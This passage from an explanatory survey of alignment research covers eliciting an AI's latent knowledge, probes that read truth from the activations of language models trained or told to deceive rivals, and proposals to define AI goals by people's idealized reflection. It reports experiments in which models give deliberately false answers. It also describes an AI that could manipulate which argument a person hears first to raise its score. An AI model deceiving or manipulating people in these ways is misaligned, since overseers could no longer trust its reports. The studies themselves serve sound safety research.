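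This theorem is close to the first counterexample from the 2021 report, and its premise nearly contains its conclusion. A training strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. A method that happened to favour honesty for reasons nobody understood would still count as indifferent. The theorem therefore shows only that correct answers alone can't make developers certain that training has succeeded, not that training on correct answers will fail.

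The proofs make several assumptions:

- The agent and the evaluator share the same variables, and each question refers to one of them unambiguously. This excludes the mismatched concepts discussed above.
- The agent correctly perceives whatever it observes.
- The evaluator has a correct model of the world and gives its best guess, so its mistakes come only from what it can't observe. Friedl and colleagues call this "still overly optimistic".
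- For the first theorem, the best answer has to depend on the state of the environment, and the answer must not change that environment. Even then, the result holds for almost all such environments, not every one.

The last assumption holds when the reporter is trained on recorded videos, but not when its answers determine which plan the vault carries out, because those answers then affect what happens to the diamond.

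Relaxing the third assumption would probably make things worse. The proof of the first theorem uses the evaluator's verdicts but not the reasoning behind them, so a false axiom that leads to predictable wrong verdicts would be another source of learnable mistakes. Friedl and colleagues mention an evaluator with an imperfect model as an example. Relaxing the first assumption is harder because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the agent's model.

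They also prove a more hopeful result under much stronger assumptions. If an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so an evaluator who rewards true answers also rewards honesty. This helps only with questions that the evaluator can mark correctly, and eliciting latent knowledge is mostly about questions that the evaluator can't.

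### Probes that pick up the wrong thing

Researchers can test part of this problem with probes, simple formulas fitted to a language model's internal activations to read off a property such as whether a statement is true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced a method that finds such formulas without using correct answers. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could instead find a formula that detects whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues found that probes fitted to a model's middle layers usually recovered the model's knowledge, even when its answers were false.

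*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can be perfectly accurate in training and still be ambiguous. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either one.

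Jayabahu tested the probes on conversations with rivals. A score of 1 means a probe ranked every case with a true bit of 1 above every case with a true bit of 0. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking was completely reversed. The table gives scores for the models' final layers.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted to allies only | Probe fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
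| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards but always giving rivals the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the probe fitted on conversations with allies tracked the prescribed answer instead of the truth, although the true bit was still readable from the activations. In several of the models, the same kind of probe read the truth perfectly in earlier layers, which is consistent with Mallen and colleagues' finding. The Mistral result shows that the labels alone don't determine which property a probe will track. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were perfect on held-out conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

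Two different properties fit every training label, so the prescribed answer creates the same ambiguity as the human simulator, even though it isn't a human's mistaken belief. Fitting a probe to both kinds of conversation resolved the ambiguity, but it also used about twice as many examples, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement. More importantly, it required correct labels for the deceptive cases, which people wouldn't have for an attack they can't detect.

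The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a further test, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and it deceived rivals less consistently. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation again reached 1.000, but only in later layers, which suggests it was reading something the model had computed. Jayabahu also found that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. In one case, pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers true.

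### Training without reliable labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy questions and are then tested on harder ones. They cite two studies from 2025 that show why such methods would be useful. One found that training on mistaken human labels could make a model less accurate than it was before. The other found that training on human feedback could make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

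In one test, a model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but the outputs of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers think these methods find whatever property is most prominent in the model's activations. If what a person would believe is more prominent than the truth, such a method may find the human simulator even if it was never trained on a mistaken label.

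Training on easy questions did better in one case. A probe fitted to simple comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. No method was reliable across all the tests, and combining several methods helped only partly.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports more encouraging results for weak evaluators. It uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for how well it helps predict other participants' answers. The participants were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the evaluator was a model about a sixtieth of their size. Training with these scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. Because only one participant was told to deceive, the experiment doesn't test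 what happens when all of them share the same error.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method that tells a model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If training includes no ideal evaluator, developers have to trust the model to extrapolate correctly beyond the best evaluator it has seen.

### Which results depend on the human

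The basic negative result only requires the human to produce labels by a process that an AI can imitate and that fails in some situation outside training. A person who reasons with a Bayes net meets both conditions, and so does one who deduces from false axioms or learns on a limited budget. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem doesn't even require the evaluator to be human.

A solution would have to work for people as they are, so success with a human who uses a Bayes net would be only one step. A co-author of the 2021 report said it was very plausible that a new counterexample would then appear for humans who don't reason that way. The same co-author thought that if the problem of matching concepts is impossible to solve, it is most likely also impossible for a human with a Bayes net. If so, the simple case is a good place to look for an impossibility, but researchers who find a solution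 there would still need to extend it to more realistic humans.

The negative results about particular remedies depend more on the assumed model of the human. Whether a penalty on computation time favours the honest reporter depends on how hard the human's reasoning is to simulate, and the counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on how easily people can learn. A more realistic model may also give the builder new tools. A human who can run experiments might catch tampering that a human modelled as a fixed Bayes net would miss, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" allows builders to exploit such abilities.

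## Defining good outcomes by what people would want after long reflection

Even if an honest reporter told people everything an AI knows about a plan, they would still have to decide whether they wanted the result. They might decide badly because they were in a hurry, or because they held values they would give up after hearing a good argument. Some proposals therefore define a good outcome as one that people would want after reflecting for far longer than anyone has. Reward inference requires the designer to say which parts of someone's behaviour are errors, whereas this definition leaves that to the person, by counting as an error whatever they would correct after enough reflection.

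In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

### Who reflects, and for how long

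Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea from Fred's boxes to everyone alive. An AI would study people's minds and work out what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the AI would not simply follow the majority. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards one particular future.

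Yudkowsky considers how far the conclusions of the imagined reflection are from a person's present views, but doesn't say how long the reflection lasts. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Distant conclusions count for less, especially as reasons to do something. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

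The first AI would work out what software people would want running, then replace itself. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating their wishes or a constitution, or people might want no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky declared it obsolete. He now thought his rules about agreement might make the first AI too hard to replace, so most of them belonged in whatever people chose later.

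Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal, instead of the goal itself. Christiano's procedure begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The simulated person lives in a simple virtual environment with unlimited computing power, and can think for as long as they like and run copies of themselves to help. They then output a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. Nobody has to run this simulation, because the AI only needs to estimate its output. Christiano said that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the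 problem of controlling AI.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* briefly states the same idea, defining the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

In an appendix to their report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues replace the simulated thinker with a chain of people living fairly normal lives. Suppose Ruth's AI is considering whether to lock her door tonight. Ruth compares the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow, such as one who slept safely behind a locked door and one who missed a meal. The AI answers her questions about them honestly, and she picks the one she most wants to decide for her. That delegate then chooses among the people who might exist a day later, and the process repeats many times. The AI then takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like most. Each person only has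 to judge about a day ahead, but the last delegate may have had decades to learn. Ruth can also delegate to somebody else if she thinks they would choose more wisely.

| Proposal | Who reflects | For how long | With what help | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive | No fixed limit, but distant conclusions count for less | More knowledge, faster thinking and each other's company | What system should run next |
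| Christiano's 2012 definition | One simulated person, with copies | As long as they like | Unlimited computing power | A number for the AI to maximise |
| Chain of delegates | One person, then a series of chosen successors | About a day per step, for many steps | Honest answers from the AI | A score for each possible action |

Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI doesn't need to predict in detail what people would conclude after decades of thought, which no AI could do. It can keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them, and wait until they have worked out what they want. An AI seeking power for itself would also have to reason about how its later copies would use what it gained, so Christiano and colleagues hope that an equally capable AI could do the same for people. This argument suits the chain of delegates better than the 2012 definition, because an AI could be very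 good at gaining influence and still be unable to work out anything about an enormous hypothetical computation. In a practical system, the humans standing in for long reflection, such as a person answering questions through amplification, would also have much less time and help than under any of these definitions.

Each proposal assumes that reflection improves people's judgement and that the person who finishes reflecting can still speak for the person who started. A definition that needs a single answer also requires reflection to settle on the same answer regardless of the order in which the person considers things.

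### Mistakes that knowledge can correct

Philosophers had been developing similar definitions, called ideal-adviser theories, for years, and Muehlhauser and Helm recommended these theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. His example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign city and longs for a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

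The informed Lonnie is giving advice rather than setting an example, since he may not be thirsty himself. Michael Smith makes the same distinction with a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A calm version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But that version would advise the real player to stay away, because the real player might hit him.

These cases support the assumption that reflection improves judgement, but each involves a mistake or a risk that more information would reveal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that idealization is appealing partly because people have such cases in mind, but that using it to resolve conflicts between a person's values is harder. Complete knowledge of the world may not tell someone how much loyalty should count against fairness, in which case being fully informed would make the choice little easier.

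de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about predicting values that people have never had a chance to act on. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others. If it knows that Lonnie wants to recover and that fluids will help, for example, it can infer that he has reason to want fluids. This makes extrapolation much easier when one value follows from another. It helps less when two incompatible sets of values are equally rational.

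A blunter objection to extrapolating everyone's values is that most people are too selfish or cruel for the result to be any good. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this must be comparing people with a better standard, which also came from a human mind. Extrapolation would draw on the part of people that rejects a cruel future. His reply shows that people are capable of this better judgement, but not that it would prevail in everyone who reflected, and Yudkowsky says he isn't sure that it would.

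### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Ruth is considering whether people should spend their lives in simulated worlds with simulated friends, who behave just like real ones but have no minds. She will hear two arguments:

- Argument A: friendship matters because of what it is like to have a friend, so a simulated friend is as good as a real one.
- Argument B: friendship matters because somebody else is really there, so a simulated friend is worthless.

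Ruth finds whichever argument she hears first 6 out of 10 convincing. Once she accepts it, she thinks of examples in its terms, and the other argument seems only 3 out of 10 convincing. She always keeps the one she finds more convincing.

If she hears A first, she accepts it and then rejects B. If she hears B first, she accepts B and rejects A. Both views are stable, because hearing either argument again leaves the scores at 6 and 3. The two possible Ruths know the same facts, have heard the same arguments and follow the same rule, and they disagree for good. Here is how each of them might rate three futures:

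| Future | Ruth who heard A first | Ruth who heard B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated friends for everyone | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Real friends for everyone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Each person chooses | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If an AI's goal is to bring about the future that Ruth would rate highest after hearing both arguments, it has two goals, one for each order in which she could hear them. Averaging the two sets of ratings selects a single future, but not one that Ruth would rate highest after either order. Averaging also assumes that the ratings are on the same scale and that both orders deserve equal weight. Simulated friends win if A comes first in more than 80% of the orders that the designer counts, and real friends win if it comes first in fewer than 40%. Nothing about Ruth determines that percentage, so the designer chooses the future by choosing how to count the orders. A realistic case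 would be much worse, since ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders.

Asking Ruth which order is correct doesn't help, because each of the two Ruths can approve of the order that led her to what she now considers the truth. Yudkowsky wants people's wishes to determine how the AI extrapolates them, and Carlsmith explains why this is difficult. If the AI uses people's present wishes, those may conflict, and nothing can show that they are mistaken. If it uses the wishes people would have after idealization, the definition is circular. Many procedures, including some that amount to brainwashing, would be approved by the person they produce.

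Smith has the most direct reply. He holds that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires, which would mean that at least one of the two Ruths has made a mistake. He may be right, but then a definition has to include a standard of rationality that identifies the mistake, and that standard must require more than being informed, consistent and stable, because both Ruths are already all three.

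Other defenders accept that there may be several answers. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and wants a young AI that meets too much of it to leave the question open, consult a programmer or shut down safely. If different starting designs led to different but self-consistent final systems, he would be content with any that gave people a good place to live. Carlsmith also thinks some disagreement may be tolerable, because a person's idealized selves could disagree about a lot and still nearly all reject the same disasters. Both Ruths, for example, would presumably reject a future in which nobody had friends of any kind. This reply works well for an AI whose main job is to prevent what people would regret and otherwise keep their options open, but not for a definition that has to assign one number to every possible world.

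The problem is more serious if the AI controls the order in which Ruth sees the arguments. If simulated friends take fewer resources to provide, an AI optimizing for a high rating from Ruth has an incentive to show her argument A first. Christiano and colleagues try to remove this incentive by having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making people easier to please doesn't raise the score of the future they live in. They admit that this raises other difficulties, such as that the judges may not want the same things as the people who live in the future being judged.

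### What order and wording do to philosophers

Ruth's scores are invented, and real people trained to reflect might not behave like her. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

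Each participant first judged two cases in random order. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, which saves five people and kills one. In the other case, someone saves the five by putting a person in the boxcar's path, either pushing a hiker off a footbridge (Push) or pulling a lever that opens a trapdoor (Drop). Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

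Half the participants were told to reflect before answering. They had to wait at least 15 seconds and consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

The order of the cases strongly affected the ratings. Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. They rated Push and Switch as equally bad 24% of the time if Switch came first and 45% of the time if Push did. For Drop and Switch, the corresponding shares were 46% and 70%. Philosophers were about as susceptible as the other academics, and the instructions to reflect did not make the effect smaller. The sample was large enough that even a small difference between the groups would probably have been detected.

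Professors specialising in ethics showed no sign of being less affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers. The share of them who rated the two cases equally was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%. The difference between the two groups' shifts was not statistically significant.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the question described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on this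 effect still showed it.

One reply is that the wording may give people a reason to answer differently. Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme a sensible choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second such question people saw. Instead, answers to the second question moved towards those typically given under the first question's wording. They leave open whether the effects could be rational for some other reason.

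The results for general principles are more encouraging. In a 2012 study, the same researchers found that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later agreed that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, with 62% agreeing after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study, the shares were 59% and 62%, which is not a significant difference. But the cases still influenced philosophers' views on another principle. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

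In a later preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all the scenarios, framing significantly affected both groups. The effect looked larger in laypeople, but the difference was not significant. When the scenarios were analysed separately, framing had a clear effect on philosophers only in the one based on the disease question. In another scenario, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the one made a significant difference to laypeople but not to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for the philosophers, although the result for laypeople would not remain significant after correcting for the number of scenarios tested. They add that nobody could have predicted without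 experiments which effects philosophers would resist.

These experiments are good evidence that knowing about a bias and thinking for another minute don't remove it, but much weaker evidence about years of reflection, during which people could return to a question and argue about it with others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the results and were still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much. They suggest that training with feedback might work better than instruction, but feedback on a moral question requires somebody to know the right answer, and these proposals are meant for cases where nobody does.

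A computer could run the same simulated person twice from the same state, presenting the cases in a different order each time, which can't be done with a real philosopher. Comparing the answers would show whether the order mattered, but not which answer to use if they differed.

### Judgement in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, worries that human judgement could fail much as a machine-learning system can when its inputs are unlike its training data. People formed their values under a narrow range of conditions. Advanced technology could confront them with new kinds of minds, irresistible entertainments and arguments no one has had to answer before. Their reactions might then be close to random, or easy for others to exploit. An AI trying to help could cause this by accident if it changed the world faster than people could adjust.

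This worry seems to apply especially to Christiano's 2012 definition, which simulates a person who lives in an artificial environment, works with copies of themselves and may think for longer than any human has lived. Nobody knows whether a mind would stay sane under those conditions, or whether it would become wiser. The worry applies less to the chain of delegates, because its members live in something like the real world and can change slowly. But their world contains very powerful AI, and they eventually have to answer questions that present-day people lack the concepts for, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value.

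Someone could corrupt a delegate's values without the delegate noticing, even in ordinary surroundings. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides that making paperclips is the best use of a life. Nothing in those five years looks suspicious, so an AI that only answered questions people can understand might never warn anyone.

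The proposed defence relies on manipulation being rare. Suppose Ruth could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements, and she has no preference between them now. If 999 of the resulting Ruths think devoting the world to paperclips is a bad idea and one loves it, the AI should follow the 999. It doesn't have to understand how the advertisement that persuaded the other Ruth works.

The same rule fails when the rare case is the healthy one. In another example, people need a particular mixture of gases to think clearly, and any other mixture slowly drives them mad in a way outsiders can't detect. If the AI considers 1,000 possible atmospheres and only the normal one keeps people sane, 999 of the Ruths it imagines are mad, and under the rule it would follow them. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the majority when one situation is much closer to the conditions people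 are adapted to.

This is a sensible precaution, but someone still has to specify which conditions human reasoning depends on, and reflection was supposed to make such assumptions about humans unnecessary. People clearly need air, but it is harder to say whether they also need sleep, boredom, the company of strangers or the knowledge that they will die to reason well about what matters. Christiano and colleagues see this mainly as a problem that humanity would face during any period of rapid technological change, rather than one specific to alignment. That is fair, but an AI that took its goal from people who reasoned without the conditions they needed would act on their mistakes much more effectively than they could.

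### Whether the ideal person speaks for the actual one

Ideal-adviser theories assume that a single adviser could know what every possible life is like and compare them. David Sobel objected in 1994 that some experiences can't be combined in one adviser. Part of the experience of growing up in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are available, and an adviser who remembers those other lives can't experience that. The adviser could forget each life before trying the next, but would then have to remember all of them to compare them. It is unclear whether remembered lives would seem the same as they did from inside, and whether the order of remembering would matter.

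Sobel also suggested that an adviser with such vast experience might see an ordinary life the way many people see surviving with severe brain damage, and advise the actual person to die. Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. Someone who could fully appreciate every possible life would need abilities and a personality very different from Ruth's, so it isn't clear why Ruth should accept that person's verdict.

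A defender can replace the single adviser with many, each of whom knows one kind of life well, and let them vote. Then no adviser needs to have had all the experiences that don't fit into one mind. But a group needs a voting rule, and its majority preferences can form a cycle, as they can among the raters in RLHF. Railton's and Smith's theories reduce the problem of contempt, because the adviser has to consider what would be good for the actual Ruth in her circumstances, but this works only if the adviser still cares about her in the way she would want.

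Yudkowsky handles Rosati's problem by giving less weight to conclusions that Ruth couldn't follow, particularly when they would require action. The chain of delegates handles it in small steps. Ruth only has to choose a person one day away from herself, who then makes the same kind of choice, so she doesn't have to trust a sage she can't understand.

Small steps can still add up to an outcome she would hate. A chain of daily choices over ten years has about 3,650 links. If each link has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a change that ruins everything after it, the chain has less than a 3% chance of avoiding such a change. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 96%. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors could accumulate, but reply that people already run this risk, because everyone who hopes to become wiser relies on a long series of ordinary days. In their view, the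 chain at least lets cautious people keep developing at their own pace without losing influence to others who move faster.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person from the present who would look at the future the AI had extrapolated and either approve it or stop it. Such a judge could mistake moral progress for corruption. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolishing slavery was wise if it led to that. A judge from 1800 could therefore have vetoed the present. A judge from today would probably also see something horrifying in a good future, and would have to decide whether the people living in it had learned something or become insane.

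Carlsmith doubts that such a judge could always discover the answer, because there may be no fact about which of a person's idealized selves has the authority to speak for them. He suggests treating those selves as advisers, whom a person can trust to different degrees and sometimes ignore. Ruth could decide as she went along how far to follow each of them. If an AI had a fixed definition of her good, its designers would already have made that decision for her.
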